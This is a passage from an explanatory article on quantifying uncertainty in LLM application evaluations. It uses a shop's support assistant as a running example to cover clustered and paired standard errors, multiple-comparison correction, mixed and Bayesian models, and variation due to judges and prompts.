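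A new application has no logs to sample, but public conversations can sometimes stand in for them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour rates were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates on ChatGPT, but the errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks than for the other categories. WildChat also contains nothing about the shop's returns policy, so before launch the shop would do better with helpdesk emails, a field test and then a small pilot.

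Logs also leave out people who have stopped using the assistant. Suppose the assistant succeeds with 95% of requests from 800 customers and 50% of those from another 200, for an average of 86%. If half of the second group go back to phoning the shop, the average among the remaining customers rises to 90%, even though the assistant has not improved. The shop can correct for this by sampling from everyone who tried the assistant in a given month and checking its phone and email records for their later requests.

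Customers who stay may type "refund status" because full sentences used to fail. Replaying their messages won't show whether a new version can handle full sentences. Recent logs help with gradual changes in use. Williams and colleagues found that differences between successive models' conversations caused fairly small errors, but they warn against assuming the same after a sudden change in what a model can do. After such a change, the shop needs a pilot or a live comparison that includes new customers.

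The hardest objection to answer is that a sample of real use can miss rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still uses red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Evaluators can catch more rare harms with a sample of the same size by drawing more heavily from risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes using deliberately unsafe versions of a model to estimate how often the normal version would give a harmful reply to a particular query. The shop could use this method to estimate how often its assistant would mishandle the query about the smoking charger, but someone would first have to think of testing that query.

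## The case for treating test cases as a random sample

When the shop draws 200 conversations at random from its logs, the random draw justifies the standard-error formula. People build most test sets without a random draw, by writing the cases themselves or collecting them from exams, websites or code repositories.

Much of the current practice for putting error bars on such sets goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) by Evan Miller, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic. Miller asks evaluators to assume their questions were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls this a "question universe" and argues that the average score across this universe is the real object of interest. A model's score on one test is then an estimate of its underlying skill, and standard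 statistics can show how much the score might have changed with a different draw of questions.

### The standard error of a score

Miller splits each result into two parts:

score on case i in trial k = xᵢ + εᵢₖ

Here xᵢ is the assistant's long-run pass rate on case i, and εᵢₖ is the luck of a single trial, which averages out to zero. If staff run every case K times and average the results, xᵢ stays the same and the variance of the luck shrinks to 1/K of its original size. The variance of one case's average is therefore the between-case variance (how much xᵢ differs from case to case) plus the within-case variance (the typical variance of the luck) divided by K. Averaging over n independent cases divides all of this by n:

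variance of the mean score = (between-case variance + within-case variance / K) / n

The standard error is the square root of that. Suppose that of the shop's 200 cases, 160 always pass, 10 always fail and 30 pass 60% of the time. The expected score is 89%, as before, and the calculation is:

- within-case variance: (30 × 0.6 × 0.4) / 200 = 0.036
- between-case variance: (160 × 1² + 30 × 0.6² + 10 × 0²) / 200 − 0.89² ≈ 0.062
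- standard error with one trial per case: √((0.062 + 0.036) / 200) ≈ 2.2 points
- standard error with five trials per case: √((0.062 + 0.036/5) / 200) ≈ 1.9 points

The figure for one trial matches the simple formula's result because the two variances of a pass-or-fail score always add up to 0.89 × 0.11. Running the set five times takes 1,000 runs and barely improves the precision, and even unlimited repetition would leave a standard error of 1.8 points. Using those 1,000 runs on 1,000 different cases would reduce it to 1.0 points.

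How much repetition helps depends on how many cases the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In Miller's illustration, the pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unlimited repetition would make the interval 42% narrower. The gain may be much smaller on real tests. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by only 14%. They tested at one fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, and repetition would probably help more at a higher one.

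Writing a new case usually costs more than rerunning an old one, however. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of trials per case that makes the best use of a budget:

K = √((within-case variance / between-case variance) × (cost of a new case / cost of a run))

If the shop spends £5 writing and checking a case and 20p running and scoring it, the answer is √(0.58 × 25), or about four.

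Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the randomness in a model's answers, unless the application will run at that lower temperature in use. For example, a model's chance of answering correctly might range evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every pass rate becomes either 0 or 1. The within-case variance disappears, but the between-case variance triples, and repeating each case can't reduce it. The average score can change too. If the chances range evenly from one third to 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%, so the test would overstate the accuracy that users get at the original temperature.

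### Cases that share a document

The formula divides by n because it treats the cases as independent. Suppose instead that staff wrote the 200 questions from 40 help pages, five to a page. If the search tool can't find the page on international returns, the assistant will probably fail all five questions about it, and the last four failures add little information beyond the first.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. For clusters of m cases whose scores have a correlation of ρ within each cluster:

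design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five questions per page and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 200 questions then carry as much information as 200 / 2.2, or about 91, independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, from 2.2 to 3.3 points, and the interval around 89% widens from 85–93% to about 83–95%. The effective sample size would be 200 if the correlation were zero and 40, one for each page, if it were 1.

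Miller's version doesn't need a value for ρ or clusters of equal size:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different cases from the same cluster, and s̄ is the average score. A pair adds a positive amount if both cases pass or both fail, and a negative amount if one passes and the other fails. Miller applied this correction to Anthropic models on several benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which repeats 250 maths problems in ten languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%.

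The AIDX test of the Assure.ai chatbot had the same structure, with ten disguised versions of each request. If the results for the versions of a request had a correlation of 0.3, the 680 cases would provide about as much information as 184 independent cases.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of ignoring clustering, using school maths problems that software generates by changing the details in a template. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. When 100 problems came from ten templates, the intervals were just as wide but contained the true score only 51% of the time. Redrawing whole templates to calculate the interval, a standard cluster method, raised coverage only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. Estimating the correlation on separate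 pilot questions and widening the interval to match raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on tests concentrated in few templates. The shop could use the correlation from its previous test in the same way.

Groups of cases are clusters in this sense only if a new version of the test could contain different groups. In another of Qiu's experiments, the groups were combinations of maths topic and difficulty level. Ordinary intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when each new test drew its own selection of groups, but 99% of the time when every test had the same mix. The 18 cells in the shop's coverage table are like the fixed mix, since a new version of the test would have the same cells in the same proportions. Help pages are clusters, because a new test might use other pages.

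Sometimes nobody has recorded which cases belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) used software that places prompts with similar meanings close together, and found some clustering in all 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined. They then tested two small language models on four sets of adversarial prompts with a method that infers the clusters. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their method treats every prompt in a cluster as equally likely to succeed, which may be too strict for a support assistant, because changing "opened" to "unopened" can decide whether a customer gets a refund.

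### Two versions on the same cases

Suppose the shop tests versions A and B of its assistant on the same 200 cases. Version A passes 170 (85%) and version B passes 178 (89%). The results overlap like this:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 164 | 6 |
| A fails | 14 | 16 |

If A and B had faced separate sets of 200 cases, the variances of the two scores would add up:

√((0.85 × 0.15 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 200) ≈ 3.4 points

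But they faced the same cases, so neither version had an easier test. The shop can give each case a difference score: +1 if only B passed, −1 if only A passed and 0 if they agreed. The average difference is (14 − 6) / 200, or 4 points. Its standard error is:

√((20/200 − 0.04²) / 200) ≈ 2.2 points

Pairing cut the standard error by a third without extra runs, because the versions tend to score low on the same cases. Their scores here have a correlation of 0.57, and Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks.

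The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.3 to +8.3 points, so B could be slightly worse than A on the wider population of cases. With only 20 disagreements, an exact calculation is safer. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would occur about 12% of the time. B is the better choice if it costs the same and nothing else separates them. Before switching, staff should read the six cases that only A passed, because six wrong refunds could matter more than 14 better answers about delivery times.

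Repeated trials are much more useful in a paired comparison than for a single score. Pairing removes the variance due to difficulty that the versions share, so much of what remains is luck. Suppose each version has a within-case variance of 0.036. Luck then accounts for 0.072 of the 0.098 variance in the difference scores. Five trials per case for each version would reduce the standard error from 2.2 to 1.4 points, and the confidence interval around a 4-point gain would exclude zero.

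Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that luck usually added more noise than the differences between questions that remained after pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and adding repeated trials lowered it to between 2 and 4. Wang studied only tests whose questions have correct answers and did not adjust for clusters. If the shop's cases come from 40 help pages, the shop should apply the cluster formula to the difference scores.

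Wang also found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score when a test has one trial per question. In the shop's case, both are 2.2 points. Given the number of questions, a reader can use this rule to judge roughly whether the gap between two published scores could be chance.

### Many comparisons

If the shop has nine versions, comparing every pair takes 36 tests, and false alarms build up across them just as they do across daily monitoring checks. If all nine versions were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 84%. Tests that share a version are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

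Holm's method is a common correction based on p-values. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions were really equal. Staff sort the 36 p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 36 comparisons at or below 5%.

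*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that performs this correction, along with paired and clustered calculations. To demonstrate the library, the paper reanalyses the published scores of nine models from 2024 and earlier on MMLU, a test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not statistically significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs. Without the correction, all three would have been significant at the 5% level by the ordinary unpaired formula.

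Chandrahas calls three out of eight an upper bound because only the models' total scores were public. Pairing the models' answers, which the reanalysis couldn't do, would probably have separated more of the neighbours. But the bound assumes that the questions are independent, and Llewellyn and colleagues found clusters within individual MMLU subjects. Most application tests also have far fewer than 14,000 questions. When Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 problems, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbours could have been chance.

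The shop can lose less statistical power to correction by deciding in advance which comparisons it needs. If it only wants to know whether any of eight new versions beats the current one, it has to correct for eight comparisons instead of all 36 pairs among the nine versions.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Miller's formulas estimate generalized accuracy, but evaluators sometimes want only benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the specific cases in the test set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) shows that the two need separate intervals, even if the best single estimate of both is 89%.

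*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme example of the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Suppose an application always passes half the cases in a set of 200 and always fails the other half. Every rerun produces exactly 50%, so benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty. But the application might pass 93 or 108 cases in a different set of 200, so generalized accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

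In general, benchmark accuracy leaves out the between-case variance, because nobody is drawing new cases:

variance for benchmark accuracy = within-case variance / (n × K)

For the shop's 200 cases, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Trials per case | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy | All runs counted as separate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

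The last column shows the result of a common mistake, which is treating 1,000 runs, with five trials per case, as 1,000 independent cases. The resulting standard error of 1.0 points is wrong for both kinds of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling runs in their data gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. The shop also needs at least two trials per case to calculate the benchmark column, because a single pass doesn't show whether a case always passes or passed by luck.

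Evaluators disagree about how often benchmark accuracy is the right target. Ye recommends it for reporting performance on a published benchmark and for comparing two models on the same problems. Wang thinks it is rarely appropriate, except where the goal is to answer those particular questions, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions. The shop can use benchmark accuracy on its fixed cases to check whether an update has broken anything that used to work, but it needs generalized accuracy to judge which version will serve customers better. A gap between two versions can be statistically significant for the fixed cases but not for the wider population, so a report that gives an interval without saying which accuracy it is for can mislead.

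### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a third way to calculate uncertainty, the generalized linear mixed model. It is an established tool in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. A simple model of this type for several versions of the shop's assistant is:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = α + βⱼ + uᵢ

Its terms are:

- pᵢⱼ is the chance that version j passes case i in one trial. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a pass, which can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
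- α is the log-odds for the current version on a case of typical difficulty.
- βⱼ is the amount by which version j raises or lowers the log-odds. It is zero for the current version.
- uᵢ is the ease or difficulty of case i. The model treats these values as random draws from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ.

The model is "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, such as βⱼ for the versions the shop chose to compare, with random effects, such as uᵢ for cases that represent a larger population. The equation therefore includes Miller's assumption about that population.

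Suppose α is 3 and σ is 2. The current version passes a typical case about 95% of the time, but a hard case with uᵢ = −3 only 50% of the time. A new version with βⱼ = 0.5 would pass the typical case 97% of the time and the hard one 62%. The shop gets generalized accuracy by averaging over the whole bell curve. For the current version, this average is about 87%, which is lower than the 95% for a typical case because hard cases lower the average more than easy ones can raise it.

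Evaluators can add terms to suit the test. The shop could include a random effect for each of its 40 help pages to account for the clustering. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a similar model to analyze language models' answers to yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. Its equation has a fixed effect for each language model, another for each question and a random effect for each paper. The study compared each language model with one baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and found no significant difference for four of the models.

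Mixed models can handle partial credit too. In their talk *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, Kuhn and Couch (2025), two developers at the software company Posit, call Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic" because standard statistical models already cover nearly every variation of the problem. In their example, three language models attempted each of 25 programming tasks three times, and each attempt was scored as incorrect, partly correct or correct. They estimated that the odds of a better score were 1.73 times as high for Claude 4 Sonnet as for GPT-4.1, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 3.26. The interval includes 1, so even with the more elaborate statistical model, 25 tasks were too few to rule out no difference between the two language models.

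Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual general knowledge). NIST shows the estimates for some of the models on GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave similar accuracy figures but different intervals. The simple formula gave intervals much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. It also gave the widest intervals for generalized accuracy, where using several trials per question narrowed them and the mixed model narrowed them further.

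The mixed model is more precise because it makes more assumptions. The simple form above assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve and that a better version of the application raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every case. A new version that did better on refunds but worse on orders would break the second assumption unless the shop added a term for it. NIST finds that mixed models work well when they are "well specified", and it offers some ways to check this. If the shop tested a single version once on 200 unrelated cases, it would gain little by using a mixed model instead of the simple formula.

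Evaluators can also use the mixed model to find out where the variation comes from. The models that Keller and colleagues tested averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of penguins and one about whether arguments are logically valid. But results on the penguin task varied more from question to question, and less when a model repeated the same question, than results on the logic task. An evaluator with money for more runs would therefore do better to add new questions to a task like the penguin one and repeat existing questions in a task like the logic one.

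The difficulty labels in a coverage table may not match how hard the cases are for a model. When NIST estimated how difficult GPQA-Diamond questions were for models, the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. The shop's staff may likewise find that the assistant handles many of their "hard" cases easily and fails on some "routine" ones.

### When nobody made a random draw

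All of these calculations for generalized accuracy rely on random sampling, which usually didn't happen. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks in their review used random sampling from a defined set of tasks, and only 7.0% used it exclusively. Another 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data were easy to get. Zhou and colleagues calculate intervals for new problems, but they call that reading of their results an idealisation because they took the most recent problems from a website instead of sampling from a defined population.

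Statisticians had this argument long before language models. In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, Berk and Freedman (2001) discuss a researcher who has data on the women living in one shelter for victims of domestic abuse. The researcher can describe only those women, which needs no standard error. A second option is to treat them as a random sample of residents from all the shelters in the area, a real population, although nobody sampled from it. A third is to treat them as a random sample of all the women whom similar circumstances might have brought to a shelter. Berk and Freedman object most to the third option because "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary," and this population is defined as whatever the data could be a random sample of.

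Miller's super-population and NIST's population of cases similar to those in the benchmark are both of this kind. Anthropic argues that the original conclusions should generally hold for a new test whose questions have the same distribution of difficulty. That is true, but the manager has no reason to think that next month's customers will ask questions with that distribution.

Berk and Freedman add that the formula can be wrong even for the imaginary population, because the data people produce are rarely independent. They simulated probation officers whose chance of citing someone was 50% after a citation and 10% otherwise. In a sample of 100 with 17 citations, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.8 points, but the true figure was 5.8. In a variation where officers looked back at one of their last four cases, the true figure was 6.2 and the dependence was much harder to spot. Testers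 can easily create the same kind of dependence. A tester who finds that the assistant confuses exchanges with refunds is likely to write several more cases about exchanges before moving on.

NIST reasonably replies that evaluations become more valid when evaluators adopt an explicit model and disclose its assumptions. Anyone who quotes a score of 89% as a forecast already assumes that the test cases resemble future ones. Writing "we treat these 200 cases as independent draws from the requests that customers will send" doesn't make the assumption any less true, and it lets a colleague from the helpdesk challenge it. The calculation also guards against overconfidence. If a different 200 cases of the same kind could plausibly reverse a 4-point gain, the shop shouldn't count on the gain holding up with real customers.

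Stating the assumption can also lead the shop to test it. The shop could ask two teams to write 100 cases each without consulting one another. If the assistant passes 94% of one team's cases and 80% of the other's, the gap is about three times its standard error. The shop would then know that who writes the cases affects the result, and that it was wrong to describe the 200 cases as independent draws.

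But an explicit model can't correct for requests that never had a chance of entering the test set. Everyone on the two teams knows the product names and spells them correctly, so even if both teams score 89%, their agreement gives no information about customers who ask for a refund on "the wireless thing for the bath".

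## The case for varying prompts, settings and graders

The shop's two teams write their cases separately, but suppose the same judge scores both sets with the same instructions. If that judge fails to notice when a reply leaves out the returns deadline, both scores will be too high, and adding a third team's cases won't reveal the problem. Some evaluators therefore want to vary the conditions of a test as well as its cases. They argue that a test with one prompt template, one sampling setting and one judge measures only one configuration. More cases make the estimate for that configuration more precise, but they don't show how much the results would differ under another configuration.

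The choice of judge can change a ranking. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and then had each model score all the answers. Three different models came top, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B came last on the panel's average but tied for first when it was the judge. When a single randomly chosen judge did all the scoring, the winner differed from the panel's winner in 51% of repeated samples.

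Judges can also be inconsistent. Scale AI's *smoothing out llm variance* describes a project that used judges to test a student-assistant chatbot. Repeating exactly the same evaluation gave different results, and the margin of error was large enough to invalidate any comparison between two versions.

The remedy depends on which source of variation is largest. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* points out that adding items doesn't help if the problem is disagreement between raters.

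### Splitting the variation into parts

Evaluators can measure each source of variation with variance decomposition, a method that researchers in educational testing developed for exams with several questions and several markers. The evaluator first crosses the factors, testing every combination of them. The shop might have each of three judges score 30 stored replies five times under each of three wordings of the scoring instructions, which takes 30 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 1,350 scores.

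The next step is to compare averages. This small extract shows how often two of the judges passed three of the replies:

| Reply about | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Broken kettle | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Missing refund | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 65% |

A main effect is the difference between one row's or column's average and the overall average. It is +5 points for judge A and −5 points for the kettle reply. If only these main effects mattered, judge A would pass the kettle reply 65 + 5 − 5 = 65% of the time. It passes it 90% of the time, and the extra 25 points are an interaction, an effect specific to this combination of judge and reply. Comparing only the judges' averages, which are 10 points apart, would hide their 60-point difference on the kettle reply.

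Software then estimates the variance of each kind of effect across all 1,350 scores, usually with a mixed model like NIST's. The remaining variance, called the residual, is mostly the variation between repeated scores of the same reply by the same judge under the same wording.

### Projecting the error of other designs

Once the shop has these variances, it can calculate the standard error of designs it hasn't tried. For N cases, V prompt wordings, M judges and R repetitions, with every combination tested:

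variance of the score = C/N + P/V + J/M + C:P/(N × V) + C:J/(N × M) + P:J/(V × M) + E/(N × V × M × R)

C, P and J are the variances of the main effects of cases, prompt wordings and judges. C:J is the variance of the interaction between cases and judges, and likewise for the other pairs. E is the residual variance. The formula follows *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) but adds a J/M term for evaluators who want to generalise to other judges.

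Suppose the shop's pilot gives C = 0.040, P = 0.0004, J = 0.001, C:P = 0.004, C:J = 0.020, P:J = 0.0002 and E = 0.032. The projections are:

| Design | Scores needed | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 replies, one wording, one judge | 200 | 4.6 |
| The same, with ten scores per reply | 2,000 | 4.4 |
| 2,000 replies, one wording, one judge | 2,000 | 4.1 |
| 200 replies, all combinations of three wordings and three judges | 1,800 | 2.7 |
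| 200 replies, with the nine combinations taking turns | 200 | 3.1 |

For 200 replies and one configuration, the ordinary formula would give a standard error of 2.2 points, less than half the true figure. For 2,000 replies it would give 0.7 points, when the true figure is still 4.1. The terms P, J and P:J make up less than 2% of the variance of a single score, but more replies don't reduce them, so they account for about three-quarters of the variance of the final result in the first design.

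The last design takes no more model calls than the first, because each reply gets one score while the wordings and judges rotate. Zhu and colleagues prove that if each judge is lenient or strict by a constant amount, rotation gives a variance no higher than choosing judges at random or having every judge score every answer, for the same number of judge calls. With five judge calls per question on MT-Bench, rotation reduced the share of samples that produced a different winner, from 51% to 20%.

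The projections also depend on whether each factor's levels are a random sample or a fixed choice. Levels are a random sample if they stand in for others the evaluator might have used. Three wordings of the scoring instructions usually stand in for many equivalent wordings, so P/V belongs in the formula. If the conclusion concerns only the levels tested, they are a fixed choice. Messing treats temperature as fixed because a model behaves qualitatively differently at 0 and at 1, and results at those settings don't predict results at others.

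Judges can be treated as fixed or as a sample of possible judges. Zhu and colleagues treat their five judges as the complete panel, so the error from judges' general leniency disappears when all five do an equal share of the scoring. Messing also treats judges as fixed. If the shop did the same with its three judges, the standard error of the rotating design would fall from 3.1 to 2.5 points, but the result would apply only to those three judges. If the shop treated them as a sample, it would have a poor estimate of how much judges vary in general, because it has only three.

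Comparing two versions of the assistant is easier than scoring one, because if the same judges score both with the same wordings, a judge's general leniency raises both scores equally and cancels out. A judge's preference for one version's style remains in the difference, and Messing's model doesn't separate this interaction between judge and version.

### The Total Evaluation Error study

Messing calls this approach Total Evaluation Error. In the study's safety test, three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) classified 141 items from the AILuminate benchmark as safe or unsafe. Each item was a prompt with a language model's response to it. Each judge classified every item eight times at each combination of five judge-prompt wordings and three temperatures, for 50,760 calls in total.

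The interaction between items and judges accounted for 43.9% of the variance of a single score. The average effects of wording, temperature and judge together accounted for only about 2%. The judges called similar shares of the responses unsafe, but they often disagreed about which ones.

More capable judges didn't agree more when Messing tested whether weaker judges' mistakes explained the disagreement. Three sets of judges scored the same 24 items. The interaction made up 24% of the variance for the original judges and 61% for a stronger set (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The exact shares are uncertain with so few items, and the original judges' share was 44% on 141 items.

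Messing then tested how misleading a single configuration would be. For each of the 45 combinations of wording, judge and temperature, Messing calculated the ordinary 95% interval and checked whether it contained the average over all 45. The ordinary intervals contained the average for 80% of the combinations, while intervals that allowed for the omitted sources of variation contained it 93% of the time. The average is based only on the three judges' ratings, so the check doesn't show whether those ratings were right.

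The full design put the share of safe responses at 94.2%, plus or minus 2.8 points. Messing's projections for other designs imply these margins:

- twice as many items, at twice the number of calls: about 2.2 points;
- five more repetitions of every score: still about 2.8 points;
- one judge, at a third of the calls: about 4 points.

A cheap pilot can help plan a better design. In a test of how conservative some political texts were, a $16 pilot with 30 items identified the same main sources of variation as a $75 full run with 150. The pilot's projection of the final variance was within 6% for one scoring method but 26% too low for the other. Its data were a subset of the full run's, so a separate pilot might do worse.

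The largest source of variation differed between Messing's tasks:

| Share of single-score variance | Safety | Ideology, rated 1 to 5 | Ideology, choosing between two texts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between items in a category | 18% | 72% | 13% | 43% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 44% | 13% | 30% | no judge |
| Average differences between judges | under 1% | 2% | 21% | no judge |
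| Residual | 28% | 9% | 31% | 20% |
| Item-by-wording interaction | 4% | 3% | 4% | 8% |

Software can check MMLU answers without a judge, and ordinary intervals contained the target 93% of the time on that benchmark, the same as corrected ones. On the 1-to-5 ideology ratings, ordinary intervals contained the target only 49% of the time, compared with 93% for corrected intervals. If the shop's cases have exact answers, such as a delivery date, it doesn't need to vary the judge and should spend the money on more cases.

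Averaging across judges doesn't always help. When asked to choose the more conservative of two texts, Claude Haiku chose the first in 5% to 15% of comparisons, depending on the configuration, GPT-4o in 22% to 34%, and Gemini in 55% to 71%. The overall average was 34%, which Messing describes as a numerical average of three incompatible answers. Part of the problem was a tendency to choose whichever text came second, which persisted even after Messing balanced the order. An evaluator who finds this pattern needs to fix the scoring method before calculating any interval.

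Agreement isn't proof of accuracy either. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a variance analysis measures only the spread of the verdicts, and that a majority vote can still be wrong if most verdicts lean towards the wrong answer. But disagreement can show which verdicts need checking. Messing compared judges with nine human raters on 50 responses about state institutions. The judges matched the human majority every time on the third of the responses where their verdicts varied least, and 55% of the time on the third where they varied most. The shop could have staff check the replies its judges disagree on most.

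### Prompt templates

A prompt template is the fixed text that an evaluator puts around each case, such as "Answer with a single letter". In Messing's tests, its average effect accounted for only about 0.5% of the variance on MMLU. But Messing cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found that formatting changes alone could move the same model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

The two results are compatible because Sclar and colleagues changed the format, whereas Messing changed only the wording. Messing had a language model paraphrase one instruction while keeping its meaning and the required answer format. Such paraphrases may resemble each other more than instructions that several people would write independently, so the study probably understates the effect of wording.

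One of Messing's templates left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran over the length limit before giving an answer. Messing excluded the template, because scoring those responses as wrong would have made prompts responsible for 70% of the variance of the final score. The shop should therefore read the outputs from any template that gives an unusual result, and fix the template if it breaks the scoring. Including a broken template as one of several equivalent wordings would make the assistant look far more sensitive to wording than it is.

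### HiBayES and partial pooling

Testing every combination of factors divides the budget among all of them, and some may get only a handful of cases. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes Bayesian models for this situation. It is a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a description of how plausible each possible value is before the test, and updates it with the results to produce credible intervals. If the prior and the model are right, a 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

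The models are hierarchical, meaning that they represent trials within tasks and tasks within topics. This allows partial pooling, in which the estimate for each topic borrows information from the others. Suppose the shop tests four topics, and the analysis infers that topics average about 85% and typically differ from that by about 8 points. In a simple version of the calculation, this is equivalent to adding 20 imaginary cases to each topic, 17 of them passes:

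| Topic | Passes | Separate estimate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 76 of 80 | 95% | 93% |
| Returns policy | 52 of 60 | 87% | 86% |
| Refunds | 39 of 50 | 78% | 80% |
| International delivery | 2 of 5 | 40% | 76% |

The estimate for orders barely moves because its 80 real cases outweigh the 20 imaginary ones, but the estimate for international delivery moves a lot because it has only five real cases. A Bayesian analysis of that topic alone, treating every pass rate as equally plausible beforehand, would give an interval of about 12% to 78%. Partial pooling narrows it to about 58% to 90%.

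The narrower interval is justified only if international delivery resembles the other topics. If it relies on a different courier's tracking system and that system is broken, partial pooling will make failures caused by a real fault look like chance. Three failures out of five are a good reason to write more cases on the topic, whatever the pooled estimate is.

Luettgau and colleagues also use the framework to study settings. They tested four models on GAIA's general-assistant tasks and ran two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. More effort improved o3-mini's results at every level of difficulty. It improved o1's results on easy and medium tasks but had no clear effect on hard ones. An evaluator who tested o1 only on easy tasks and at one setting couldn't have predicted this difference between easy and hard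 tasks.

In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the questions is about 78% because most of them were about reasoning. HiBayES puts overall performance about midway between the two scores, which stops the larger test from dominating. But a midpoint weights coding and reasoning equally, which is right only for someone who cares about them equally. The shop would still need to weight its topics by their share of real conversations.

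The choice of prior also matters. The model in this example assumes that topics differ by around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, but coding and reasoning differed by nearly 1.8. Thousands of questions can override this assumption, but the shop's five cases on international delivery are too few to do so.

Luettgau and colleagues' rule for declaring two models' performance equivalent is harder to defend. It applies when one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. A version of the assistant tested on only ten cases would have a very wide interval, which could easily contain the interval for a version tested on 200. The two would then count as equivalent because there was so little data on the first, and their performance could still differ a lot.

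Still, other work supports using hierarchical models when data are scarce. In Llewellyn and colleagues' tests, using a hierarchical model to correct for related prompts reduced the average error of performance estimates by 4% to 73%. UK AISI has also used Bayesian models to assess automated graders during an evaluation, so that one analysis can estimate both the application's performance and the graders' tendencies.

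### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Setting the temperature to zero is meant to remove the randomness. At each step, a model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). At a temperature above zero, the software picks among the tokens at random, favouring those with higher scores. At zero, it always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same input should always produce the same output.

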